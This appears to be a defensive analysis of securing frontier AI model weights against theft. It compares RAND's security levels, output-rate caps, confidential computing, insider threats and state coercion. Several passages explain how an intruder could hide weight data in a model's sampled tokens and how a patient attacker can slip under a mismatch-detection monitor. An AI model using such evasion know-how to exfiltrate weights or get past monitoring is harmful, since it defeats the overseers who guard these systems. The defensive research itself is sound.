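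A thief who reaches a machine may attack its chips directly. For example, cooling memory with liquid nitrogen can preserve encryption keys long enough for the thief to read them after a restart. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the tamper protection they want on AI chips could erase a chip's secrets in response to an attack. This might work even when guards can't stop the intruders. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, for instance, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. If a chip erases its keys before such intruders can extract anything, they have little left to take.

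### Protecting staff from threats

Stronger physical and hardware security gives attackers more reason to threaten the people who have access. SL5's personal protection for executives and key staff includes security guards and support from counterintelligence specialists. RAND warns that attackers also threaten friends and relatives, but its benchmark doesn't mention protecting them. If a company guards an engineer but not her children, attackers will probably threaten the children instead.

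Home computers need protection too. In the LastPass breach, attackers exploited outdated media software on an employee's personal computer and recorded the password he used for work. A company can reduce this risk by allowing sensitive work only on its own devices and inside its own buildings.

Employees who are threatened also need a way to report it. SL3 includes an easy way to report security risks to the company's leaders, and SL4 includes guidance for staff on reporting outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. These channels work only if employees trust them. An employee who has already copied one harmless file under pressure may say nothing if she expects to be fired, so the company should make clear that early reporting will count in her favour.

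Personal protection is expensive, and the cost grows with the number of people protected. A company with 20 people who can copy the weights could plausibly protect all of them and their families, but one with several hundred would have to leave some unprotected. An attacker would need to find only one of those unprotected people.

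## Which controls work against several kinds of attacker, and which conflict?

An attacker who bribes an engineer, hacks her laptop or plants a backdoor in her software usually still has to copy a very large file out of the organization. A control on that step works against many kinds of attacker, because it doesn't depend on who is copying the file or how they got in.

### Output-rate caps

A company can enforce an output-rate cap with a cable too slow to exceed it, so even a hacker who controls every computer on the network can't raise the limit. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap around each Weight Enclave because it limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

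RAND sets its caps as a percentage of the weights' size. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights can together take out less than 1% a year. The SL4 cap is 5% a year, but it covers every network connection, including those that are uncapped at SL3. RAND offers both figures as examples and says the SL4 threshold needs more research. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set their own caps.

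A thief doesn't need the whole file. With RAND's advice to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size, the time needed is:

years to steal = useful share of the file ÷ share that can leave each year

For a 1-terabyte model, a 5% cap lets out 50 gigabytes a year. If the useful part is 100 gigabytes, a thief who uses the entire allowance needs two years to steal it.

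The useful part may be smaller still. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a small open model stayed nearly as capable at about a sixteenth of its stored size, and they think a hundredth may be possible. A larger model in the same tests lost much more of its ability, so the figure for frontier models is uncertain. It makes a big difference to the cap:

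| Useful share of the file | Time under a 1% cap | Time under a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 years | 2 years |
| One sixteenth | 6 years 3 months | 15 months |
| One hundredth | 1 year | About 10 weeks |

A cap is less effective against a patient attacker, since one who can wait two years still gets the model. It works better when the model has a short useful life. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a leak lasting months or years may finish only after the model has lost its value.

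But a model can stay dangerous after it loses its commercial value. A model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. If the useful share is one tenth, protecting such a model for five years would take a cap of 2% a year.

A cap also gives defenders more time to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At their figure of 0.1% a day, a two-year theft succeeds 48% of the time and a ten-year theft 2.6% of the time. If better monitoring raises the daily chance to 1%, the two-year theft succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. A company that already has a cap may therefore gain more from better monitoring than from a slower cable.

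The company also has to cap the total taken across all data centres and accounts, as well as the amount from each. If three data centres hold full copies and each has its own 5% cap, an intruder in all three can take a different part from each and have the whole model in eight months. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could take it in two months. For a 1-terabyte model, those quotas add up to 60 times the 1% limit.

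RAND's SL5 limit for isolated networks is 50 gigabytes a month across all forms of communication, including drives and paper. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 60% of the model's size a year, which is looser than SL4's limit. However, SL5 also requires several people to review and approve each transfer, and each storage device that leaves can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Because the limit is fixed, it also gets tighter as models grow, falling to 5% a year for a 12-terabyte model.

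A bandwidth cap does nothing against a burglar who carries out the drives. It also does little against a government that can command the developer, because the developer needs a legitimate way around the cap. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, send large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media, and a court could order the developer to make another such transfer.

### Models that serve the public

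Some of RAND's experts considered caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right, because how much a cap interferes with legitimate use depends on what the model is for.

For a 1-terabyte model, a 5% cap is about 137 megabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so the cap would allow about 4,600 such users. They assume a large provider has 100 million daily users, which would mean sending out 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model.

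Outgoing data is much easier to cap when a model works only inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on this case because they expect developers to get more of a model's value from automated research over time and less from customers. They suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and sending out only summarised results. Brown and colleagues add that a company can generate images, audio and video on separate machines, so the servers holding the language model need to send out only text.

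This assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. If a 10-gigabyte model became dangerous enough to protect, a 5% cap would allow enough output for about 46 of those ten-page users. RAND accepts that rate limits may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

For public services, researchers have tried checking the answers as well as limiting their volume. A language model writes one token at a time, using random numbers to choose each from several plausible options. An intruder who controls the server could hide data in those choices while the text still reads normally. Rinberg and colleagues propose fixing the seed, which determines the random numbers, and rerunning the same prompts on a trusted server. If the original server has not been compromised, both should choose almost exactly the same tokens.

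They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. If only a tenth of the file is useful, stealing that part would take more than 20 days.

Even on a server that isn't leaking anything, small rounding differences sometimes change a token and cause a mismatch. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of answers from such servers, depending on the model. A patient intruder can hide among these mismatches by leaking very little in each answer.

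Their monitor therefore adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by:

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest server, the score stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If half the answers are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 13 answers.

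The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If *q* is not too low, an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. The real system averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch, and limits the total risk of a false alarm, including the risk of setting *q* too low, to 1%. The guarantee also depends on customers continuing to ask similar kinds of questions, and the company has to recalibrate the monitor when it changes its software.

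In tests on four open models, the monitor caught every simulated intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. The company also has to keep the seed secret, because an intruder who knew it could imitate honest rounding errors much better. On one model, the monitor missed such an intruder leaking about 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers, although longer monitoring might have caught the leak.

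Even the undetected leak is too slow to steal a large file. At 0.03 bits per token, 100 gigabytes would take more than 25 trillion tokens. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker could run at most 200,000 fake accounts without being easy to detect. If each account received ten pages a day, the theft would take over 50 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method does not prevent the theft of small secrets.

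The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights to rerun the answers, which adds another copy to guard. The server's output cap can be very tight, since it only has to report whether the tokens match.

Brown and colleagues also tested a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in a copy of the weights that records where and when the company used that copy. The watermark survived ordinary further training, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. After a theft by either a hacker or an employee, it could show which data centre the weights leaked from. It only helps if the stolen copy turns up, and an intelligence agency would probably keep its copy hidden.

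### Confidential computing

An encryption key is small enough to get through any practical cap, so it needs a different kind of protection. Confidential computing protects the key by doing the decryption inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read.

In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe for AI chips, the process works roughly like this:

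1. The manufacturer builds a unique identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records which firmware it loaded and signs the record. This signed record is the attestation.
3. The developer's system checks the attestation and then sends the weights in encrypted form.
4. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. The chip encrypts the results before it gives the host access to that memory again.

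At SL4, RAND also requires the chip to generate the key that protects the weights and never release it. The chip may run only signed code that the company has audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's answer.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip started with approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws, that the chip is in the right country, or that nobody has opened the server and attached a probe.

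If everything works, this shuts out the data centre's owner and administrators, a hacker who takes over the host computer, and anyone who serves the host with a court order.

Chips that run only signed code protect the weights less well against the developer's own staff. Anyone who can sign code for the chips could sign a program that outputs the weights, so signing needs a two-person rule. A court could also order the developer to sign such a program.

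The chip's manufacturer can also gain access, because it signs the firmware. An attacker who steals the signing key, or a government that compels the manufacturer to use it, could replace the firmware, which enforces all the other protections. The attestation might show a new firmware version, but the developer could easily mistake it for a routine update.

In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. The version for graphics processors had no protection against physical attacks. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still describe large gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment in the computer's central processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in one company's processor could undermine another company's AI chip. Manufacturers don't promise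 protection against physical attacks, so today's products protect much better against a curious administrator than against a government laboratory that has seized the machines.

Another gap is what the draft calls a composition attack. A compromised host could request permitted operations that may each be harmless, but in an order that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses this by having the chip's firmware check the sequence of tasks, and it doesn't rely on the central processor. A developer could instead combine small operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks can't leak data, separately or together. It is still unknown whether these methods can handle training, or research into how a model works internally.

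Confidential computing and output-rate caps make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A cap would not stop an attacker from copying the decryption key, because the key is so small, but confidential computing protects it inside the chip. If a software flaw exposes the decrypted weights, the cap still limits how quickly a remote attacker can copy them. Neither control helps much against an attacker who has physical possession of the machines, so defense then depends on guards, tamper protection and chips that erase their secrets.

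### Controls that get in each other's way

Encryption can make monitoring harder. If the chip encrypts every answer for the customer, a monitor on the company's network can't search the answers for hidden data. The company has to inspect them inside the protected area or let a trusted server decrypt them.

Logs also count against the output allowance. If a 1-terabyte model has an allowance of 137 megabytes a day and each request creates a 1-kilobyte log entry, 137,000 requests would use up the whole day's allowance. The company can avoid this by keeping the log store inside the capped area.

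**Two-person cover conflicts with limiting access to a small group.** Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 17,520 hours of work a year. If each person works about 1,750 hours after holidays, illness and training, one site needs 10 people and three sites need 30. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, only 20 people may copy the weights. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being recruitable, going from 20 people to 30 raises the chance of at least two recruits from 1.7% to 3.6%.

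The company can reduce this conflict by having different people watch the room and approve copies, since the watchers don't need a login and the approvers don't need to work nights. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes this harder because it lets only people with weight-custodian clearance enter unescorted. The company could still give some people that clearance without letting them copy the weights.

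It could also lock the room outside working hours and rely on alarms and guards. Each site would then need only two people and some holiday cover, but a machine that failed on Friday night might stay broken until Monday.

Fast patching conflicts with careful vetting. RAND's deadline for security updates on staff devices falls from two weeks at SL1 to seven days at SL2, and to two days for critical updates at SL3. For production systems, the SL3 deadline for critical updates is seven days. Reviewing a large update properly in that time would be very difficult, and the higher levels also require more checks on software.

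Installing updates immediately and delaying them can both go badly wrong. Waiting a day would have protected LiteLLM's users from the malicious update, but SolarWinds customers would have had to wait about nine months, leaving every flaw fixed in that period unpatched on their machines.

A reasonable compromise is to set patching deadlines by exposure. Laptops and internet-facing servers should get critical fixes quickly, because attackers can reach them at any time. Updates for machines on an isolated network can usually wait for a full review, because an attacker has to get into that network first. Running fewer programs helps with both problems, because it leaves fewer flaws to fix and fewer updates to check.

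**Government vetting can conflict with independence from the government.** A government can check records that a private employer can't see, so its help would make vetting stronger. But if weight custodians need government clearance, the developer needs the government's permission to employ them. A government that wanted a copy of the model could threaten to withdraw those clearances.

Other kinds of government assistance create a similar dependence. Thiergart and colleagues say that NSA-certified encryptors may be preferable where the government makes them available. RAND expects developers to need help from the national security community, including recommendations of trustworthy hardware, to reach SL5.

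The value of state vetting depends on which attackers the developer fears. Better vetting clearly helps against foreign intelligence services. A developer that also worries about its own government could use state vetting as an additional check, but keep some of the staff who hold key shares outside that system. Those staff would be less well vetted, so the developer can't fully avoid the trade-off.

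**Building software in-house, as SL5 encourages, conflicts with keeping the staff small.** A company that replaced five outside products and needed ten engineers for each would have 50 more employees whose code runs near the weights. If each has the same 1% chance of being recruitable, there is a 39% chance that at least one is.

Some of the outside suppliers' engineers could also have planted a backdoor, so writing the software in-house may reduce the total number of people the company has to trust. The company can also vet its own engineers and review every change they make. However, nobody else uses the new software, so the company loses the other customers who might have noticed a flaw. The new engineers may also work in the same offices as the people who can copy the weights, which gives a planted employee more chances to befriend one of them.

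Hiring security staff also adds insiders. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for at least two dozen security staff or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 calls for about 100. SL3 also calls for giving outside testers the system's design, its code and employee credentials so that they can imitate an insider. These testers are likely to find serious weaknesses, but they will then know where those weaknesses are. The company can limit the risk by testing with a decoy weights file and cancelling the testers' credentials immediately afterwards.

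**Adding suppliers can conflict with limiting the number of vendors to trust.** A second supplier adds a barrier if an attacker must get past both suppliers' products, but a second brand of AI chip running the same model gives attackers another way in. It also adds another firmware signing key to trust, another attestation system to check, and perhaps another government that could pressure a supplier.

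If the company buys a second brand of chip only to guard against shortages, it might be cheaper to stock spare chips from one well-checked supplier. The company would still be exposed if that supplier were compromised.

### Controls compared by attacker attribute

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far. "Strong" means an attacker who relies mainly on that attribute probably needs another way in. "Partial" means the control slows or limits the attacker. "None" means it makes little difference, and "harmful" means it gives the attacker an advantage.

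The ratings assume today's hardware. Legal reach means a government's power over the developer, its suppliers or its staff. No control rates "strong" against legal reach, because a government that can command the developer can usually order it to switch a control off or approve an exception.

| Control | Authorised access | Patience | Technical skill | Physical reach | Legal reach | Money | Reason for any "harmful" |
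|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-rate cap | Strong | Partial | Strong | None | None | Partial | – |
| Confidential computing | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | – |
| Access minimisation | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | – |
| Two-person integrity | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
| Vetting by the company | Partial | None | None | None | None | Partial | – |
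| Vetting by the government | Partial | Partial | None | None | Harmful | Partial | The home government can threaten to withdraw clearances |
| Installing updates within days | None | Harmful | Partial | None | Harmful | Partial | There is little time to find a backdoor from a planted contributor or a compelled supplier |
| Long reviews before updates | None | Partial | Harmful | None | Partial | Harmful | Known flaws stay open, and attackers can find or buy ways to exploit them |
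| In-house software | Harmful | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None | More employees write code that runs near the weights |
| Two suppliers in series | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | – |
| Two suppliers side by side | None | Harmful | Harmful | None | Harmful | Harmful | The second supplier is another company to infiltrate, hack, compel or bribe |
| Key shares in several countries, for stored copies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | – |
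| Guards and hardened rooms | Partial | None | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | – |

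## Can one security level certify protection against every kind of attacker?

Guards work well against a burglar but do nothing against a court order, and the effectiveness of most other controls varies just as much by attacker. A security level replaces separate ratings for each kind of attacker with one number. The usefulness of that number depends on how RAND built the scale and whether real attackers fit it.

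### From several factors to one scale

RAND's scale, OC1 to OC5, reduces funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure to one ranking. Because each category includes the capabilities of those below it, a defence that stops an OC4 operation should also stop an OC3 gang. If that holds, one number is enough to describe an attacker.

RAND also used the scale to assign controls to security levels. Controls against each attack vector start at the level matching the weakest category of attacker that RAND's experts scored above 1 out of 5. For example, training people in advance to apply for sensitive jobs scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so controls against it start at SL4. A developer at SL3 claims protection against insiders, but this rule doesn't require it to plan for a planted insider.

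RAND applied the rule with judgment, also considering how measures interact and how many backup layers a system needs. It revised the benchmarks several times with experts.

A score of 1 covers attacks with up to a 20% chance of success in a single operation. If each attempt has a 10% chance and seven groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but the allocation rule uses the score for one attempt. A developer that attracts many weak attackers may need some controls earlier than the rule suggests.

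### A test for coverage

Attackers can't always be ranked from weak to strong. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes and argues that no single one should determine the overall risk. The paper is about the misuse of openly released models, not theft, but the same problem applies to both. For example, a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but a lot of specialist knowledge and time might belong in OC1 by budget and OC3 by expertise. RAND advises readers to pick the category that fits best and adapt their defences where the attacker differs from it.

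An attacker profile avoids having to pick. A security level can have a profile too, made up of the highest score on each attribute that it is meant to withstand. A level covers an attacker only if the attacker's profile is no higher than the level's on every attribute. If *a*ᵢ is the attacker's score on attribute *i* and *s*ᵢ is the level's, the test is:

*a*ᵢ ≤ *s*ᵢ for every *i*

Here is an invented example with four attributes, each scored from 0 to 3:

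| | Access | Patience | Skill | Legal reach | Total | Does the level cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | – |
| Criminal group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Employee | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | No |

The government is less skilled than the criminal group, and its total score is lower than the security level's. It still gets through because it scores 3 for legal reach and the level scores 0 for protection against it. Raising the level's skill score to 3 wouldn't help, because better software doesn't stop a court order.

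The example also shows why a single scale is awkward. The criminal group has more skill and the employee has more access, so neither is stronger overall. Anyone using one scale has to put them at the same level, as RAND does in OC3, or rank them by something else, such as the cost of stopping them.

A single security level would be enough if every attacker fitted under one of five profiles, each at least as high as the last on every attribute. RAND defines its categories this way, so a user can round each attacker up to the first category that includes everything the attacker can do. The government in the example would round up to at least OC4, where state resources first appear. A developer at SL3 does not claim to stop states, so rounding up keeps its claim accurate.

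But rounding up to a higher security level is expensive. A developer worried only about court orders would have to buy SL4's defences against a hundred skilled professionals, and those defences might not help. The definition of OC4 includes "legal cover", but this presumably means that the state protects its own operatives from prosecution, not that it can give the developer orders.

### Averages and weakest parts

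Anyone who wants one number from several scores can average them or take the lowest. Other security standards use various rules for this. Suppose two developers rate their protection on the same four attributes from 0 to 4:

| Developer | Access | Patience | Skill | Legal reach | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Developer A ranks first by average score and developer B ranks first by lowest score, but which is safer depends on who attacks. A government with a legal reach of 2 and no other capabilities gets past A but not B, while a hacker with a skill of 3 gets past B but not A.

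The average is the more dangerous summary, because attackers choose where to attack. A's extra protection against hackers doesn't help against a court order. The lowest score at least supports the claim that no attacker who scores 1 or less on everything can get past A. However, a developer that scored 1 on all four attributes would get the same result as A. If customers and regulators saw only the lowest score, A would have little reason to keep up its other defences.

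*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, set a company's security level by its weakest part. It estimated that in December 2024 weak protection against insiders was holding companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2. Dean made this estimate as an outsider, without inspecting the companies, and assumed that about 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights in their daily work. If the estimate was right, "level 2" was a fair warning, but it didn't identify insider protection as the problem, so a manager who saw only the level might have bought better firewalls instead.

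The result also depends on which attributes the assessor scores. Zhang cites a study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon of six agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance performance. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence came from measuring different attributes. Two security auditors could disagree in the same way if only one considered legal reach. Zhang's six attributes leave out legal reach, which is reasonable for a model that anyone can download but would be a serious gap in a study of theft.

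### Why people still want one level

RAND chose fixed levels partly because companies left to themselves can reach wildly different conclusions about how much security is enough. RAND notes that general cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. That works well enough when a company is mainly risking its own money, but the differences matter more when a theft could harm the public. With a common scale, a minister and a security engineer can discuss "SL3" without first agreeing on a list of threats. Six separate scores would also give a developer more opportunities to advertise the flattering ones.

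A shared target also helps with long-term planning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to let US developers put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. It predicts that, on the current path, AI will be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, and that work would be harder to organise across companies if each defined the goal differently.

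The best argument for a single level is that it can prevent blind spots, which RAND calls the most important concern at SL2. If a level requires every control on its list, a company that buys security software but neglects physical security cannot reach it. A strict level works like the lowest-score rule in that one missing control is enough to fail.

The argument depends on how strictly people read the list. RAND accepts that an organisation may achieve similar goals in a slightly different way. This flexibility is sensible, since a fixed list can distract a company from its particular risks. But it also lets a company describe itself as "roughly SL4" after replacing a missing control with more of something else. RAND warns that investing in defences against one of its nine categories of attack does not make up for gaps in another, which applies directly to such a company. Its example is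 a system with otherwise comprehensive security and a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights, which a thief could steal instead.

Even a strict reading doesn't cover threats that the list leaves out. RAND mostly modelled secret theft by a foreign state, so a developer could have every control from SL1 to SL5 and still have little protection against its own government. RAND also assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts.

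Following the levels in order can also delay the controls a company needs most. RAND generally recommends getting the controls at one level working well before spending heavily on the next, which is reasonable for a company that doesn't know who will attack it. But a company that mainly fears its own staff would first have to complete SL2, whose threat model leaves out insiders. RAND allows an early start on slow measures when a company has to move up several levels within a few years, and a company worried about insiders could reasonably start on insider controls early too.

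### Insiders who work with outsiders

The single scale fits OC3 least well, because OC3 contains both criminal groups and insiders. RAND justifies grouping them by saying that they cost about the same to defend against, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore includes every measure needed against either. If stopping criminal groups takes measures A, B and C, and stopping insiders takes B, C and D, then SL3 requires all four. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this grouping in 2026 and gave the same explanation.

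This is a good answer for each attacker alone. It doesn't settle what happens when they cooperate. Suppose a thief has to reach the restricted program that runs the model and then break it, with these made-up chances:

| Attacker | Reaches the program | Breaks it | Steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Employee | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Employee using the group's tools | 100% | 50% | 50% |

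A company could pass separate tests of its defences against the group and the employee, yet lose the weights in half of the attacks the two make together. In the earlier example, the partners would have an access score of 2, a patience score of 1 and a skill score of 2, which only just fit within the level's profile. The level covers them only if its designers planned for a single attacker with all of those abilities.

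RAND partly allows for this. At SL3, defenders have to assume that attackers may have unexpected access or capabilities. Skilled outside testers also receive employee credentials, so a company that runs this test properly is in effect testing its defenses against the partnership.

The feasibility scores are less reassuring. Each score describes the member of a category who is best at one vector, so in OC3 the zero-day score probably reflects a criminal group, while the score for misusing access probably reflects an employee. No score covers an attack that combines the two. RAND says that scoring vectors in isolation misses an attacker's ability to string them together, and that this ability influenced the levels only indirectly, through the experts' advice. This omission is significant because real operations usually combine several vectors.

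Dean deals with the problem by defining each category from OC3 upwards to include some ability to compromise insiders, which grows at OC4 and again at OC5. An insider may then be part of an outside group's attack or act alone. Dean assumed that about 0.5% (five in 1,000) of the employees with privileged access to a leading US company's secrets were already compromised, a figure based loosely on spies in the Manhattan Project. The estimate is speculative, but even one such person would make separate tests against insiders and outsiders a poor guide.

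### Disagreement about the top levels

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about the basics. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, SL4 and SL5 are a waste of money, and if the second is right, no developer could honestly claim SL5.

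The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones provided the most protection. This makes partial compliance very hard to interpret. A developer with 90% of the SL4 measures might have nearly all of the protection or might lack the most important measure.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from professional background. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost, while experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. A panel with more intelligence experts and fewer from traditional cybersecurity might therefore have defined level 4 differently.

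There isn't yet enough evidence to settle these disputes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leak. The defences may have worked, serious attackers may not have tried, or thefts may have gone unnoticed. Until that changes, a security level is mostly an expert prediction about attacks that haven't been observed.

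Dean makes the prediction more precise by requiring a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months, whereas RAND's SL1 to SL4 describe systems that can "likely" thwart an attacker. At 95%, ten independent attempts would still have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The two-month limit also excludes slower attacks, so a theft that took a year would not count against the developer, even though the thief would obtain the same weights.

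Level schemes in general tend to equate security with enforcing a written policy, but a company can enforce its policy perfectly and still lose the weights because the policy was wrong. Companies may also replace a disruptive requirement with something weaker and call it equivalent. SL5's fully isolated network is an obvious candidate, since few requirements would disrupt more work. Scoring each attribute separately wouldn't solve either problem, because somebody would still have to write down what a patience score of 3 requires. Realistic attack tests are a better remedy because they can expose both bad policies and weak substitutes.

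The label SL5 can also mean different things. RAND's SL5 concerns the theft of weights, while Thiergart and colleagues use the term for a broader goal that includes protecting models, research and software against tampering and disruption. Their building requirements depend on which threats a developer puts first. A developer concerned only with the theft of weights and keys could follow different rules from one that also feared sabotage, stolen algorithms or an AI model acting on its own. Both could call the result an SL5 facility, so a buyer or regulator would need to ask what it was built to withstand.

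### Separate levels for weights and insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly move away from a single security level. They use RAND's original scale for weights, renaming its levels WSL1 through WSL5 (weight security levels), and add a second scale, ISL1 through ISL5, for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. A developer that considers its weights the more likely target could aim for WSL4 and ISL2. Dean had proposed a similar split in 2025, with one scale for weights and another for "secrets".

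The same employee can face much stricter controls on model weights than on research insights. At WSL4, she would face restricted interfaces, limits on output and four independent layers of security if she tried to copy the weights. At ISL2, the company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it, encrypts the devices that store it and follows exit procedures when people leave. Behavioural monitoring and formal compartments for insights begin only at ISL3. She might have no realistic way to take the model but could still explain a new training method to a competitor. A single rating of 4 or 2 would misstate how well the company protects either its insights or its weights.

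Each insight level includes the measures from the matching weight level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A developer can therefore protect its weights better than its insights, but it can't claim ISL4 while leaving the weights at WSL2.

The two scales cover different assets, but both rank attackers from OC1 to OC5, so neither number shows whether a developer is weaker against hackers or against its own staff. The study's results also suggest that ranking attackers by strength has limited use for some attacks. Experts judged several methods feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker's budget makes little difference.

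A developer could divide its claims by attacker in the same way. It might claim level 4 against outside hackers and level 3 against insiders, and make no claim about its own government. Before claiming protection against hackers and insiders working together, it would need to test that combination. Someone who wanted a single number could take the lowest level, as long as "no claim" counted as zero. Deciding which measures support which claim would be the difficult part, because RAND's experts did not agree on which measures matter most.

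## How do other security standards combine several kinds of protection?

Other fields faced this problem long before AI developers did. A laboratory that tests bank cards has to compare a quick attack by experts with a slow attack by amateurs. The operators of a chemical plant have to decide whether a good login system makes up for a poorly isolated network. Some of their standards combine such judgements into one number, though the rules for doing so differ, and others keep them separate.

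### Adding up what an attack requires

Common Criteria (2022) is an international method for evaluating security products, also published as ISO/IEC 18045. Evaluators score each possible attack on five things it requires: time, technical expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. The sum of the scores is the attack potential, which measures how capable an attacker must be to succeed. A total of up to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything above 24 as Beyond High.

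One of the method's examples is a terminal that requires a number of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers, and a ban on 14 simple runs such as 4567 reduces that to 5,026. The terminal locks after repeated failures, so an attacker can make about 60 guesses an hour and needs 42 hours on average. This scores 1 point for time, as does any attack that takes between a day and a week. The other factors add no points, because anybody can reach the terminals and the attack requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so the total is 1.

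Very different attacks can have the same total. These three are invented, but the points come from the method's table:

| What the attack requires | Slow attack | Specialist team | Attack with inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over six months: 19 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Experts in several fields: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Known to very few people: 11 |
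| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specially made: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 23 | 23 | 23 |

All three attacks rate as High, but they need different defences. If each attack aims to recover an encryption key that the company replaces every month, the two week-long attacks would still work but the slow one would fail. The method would class the slow attack as impossible however many points it had.

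Adding the points makes sense when an attacker can make up for less of one resource with more of another, and Common Criteria notes that expertise or equipment can often substitute for time. For example, an expert might do in a week what takes a competent amateur half a year. The table suits weight theft less well because every attack longer than six months gets 19 points for time, whether an intelligence service prepares for ten years or a hobbyist spends seven months. The table also leaves out an attacker's legal reach.

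Inside knowledge also adds points, on the assumption that an attacker has to work to get it. In the third attack, knowledge and opportunity account for 15 of the 23 points. An employee whose job already provides both needs only the remaining 8, which would put the attack in the Basic band.

The method adds points only within a single attack and judges a product by its worst result across attacks. A product that claims to resist High attackers fails if one attack worth 21 points succeeds, regardless of which other attacks it withstood. The method also states that its point values have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting for different technologies. Several flaws that each seem hard to exploit can be easier to exploit together, so a good score for each flaw doesn't guarantee a good score for the product.

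### Taking the lowest or highest rating

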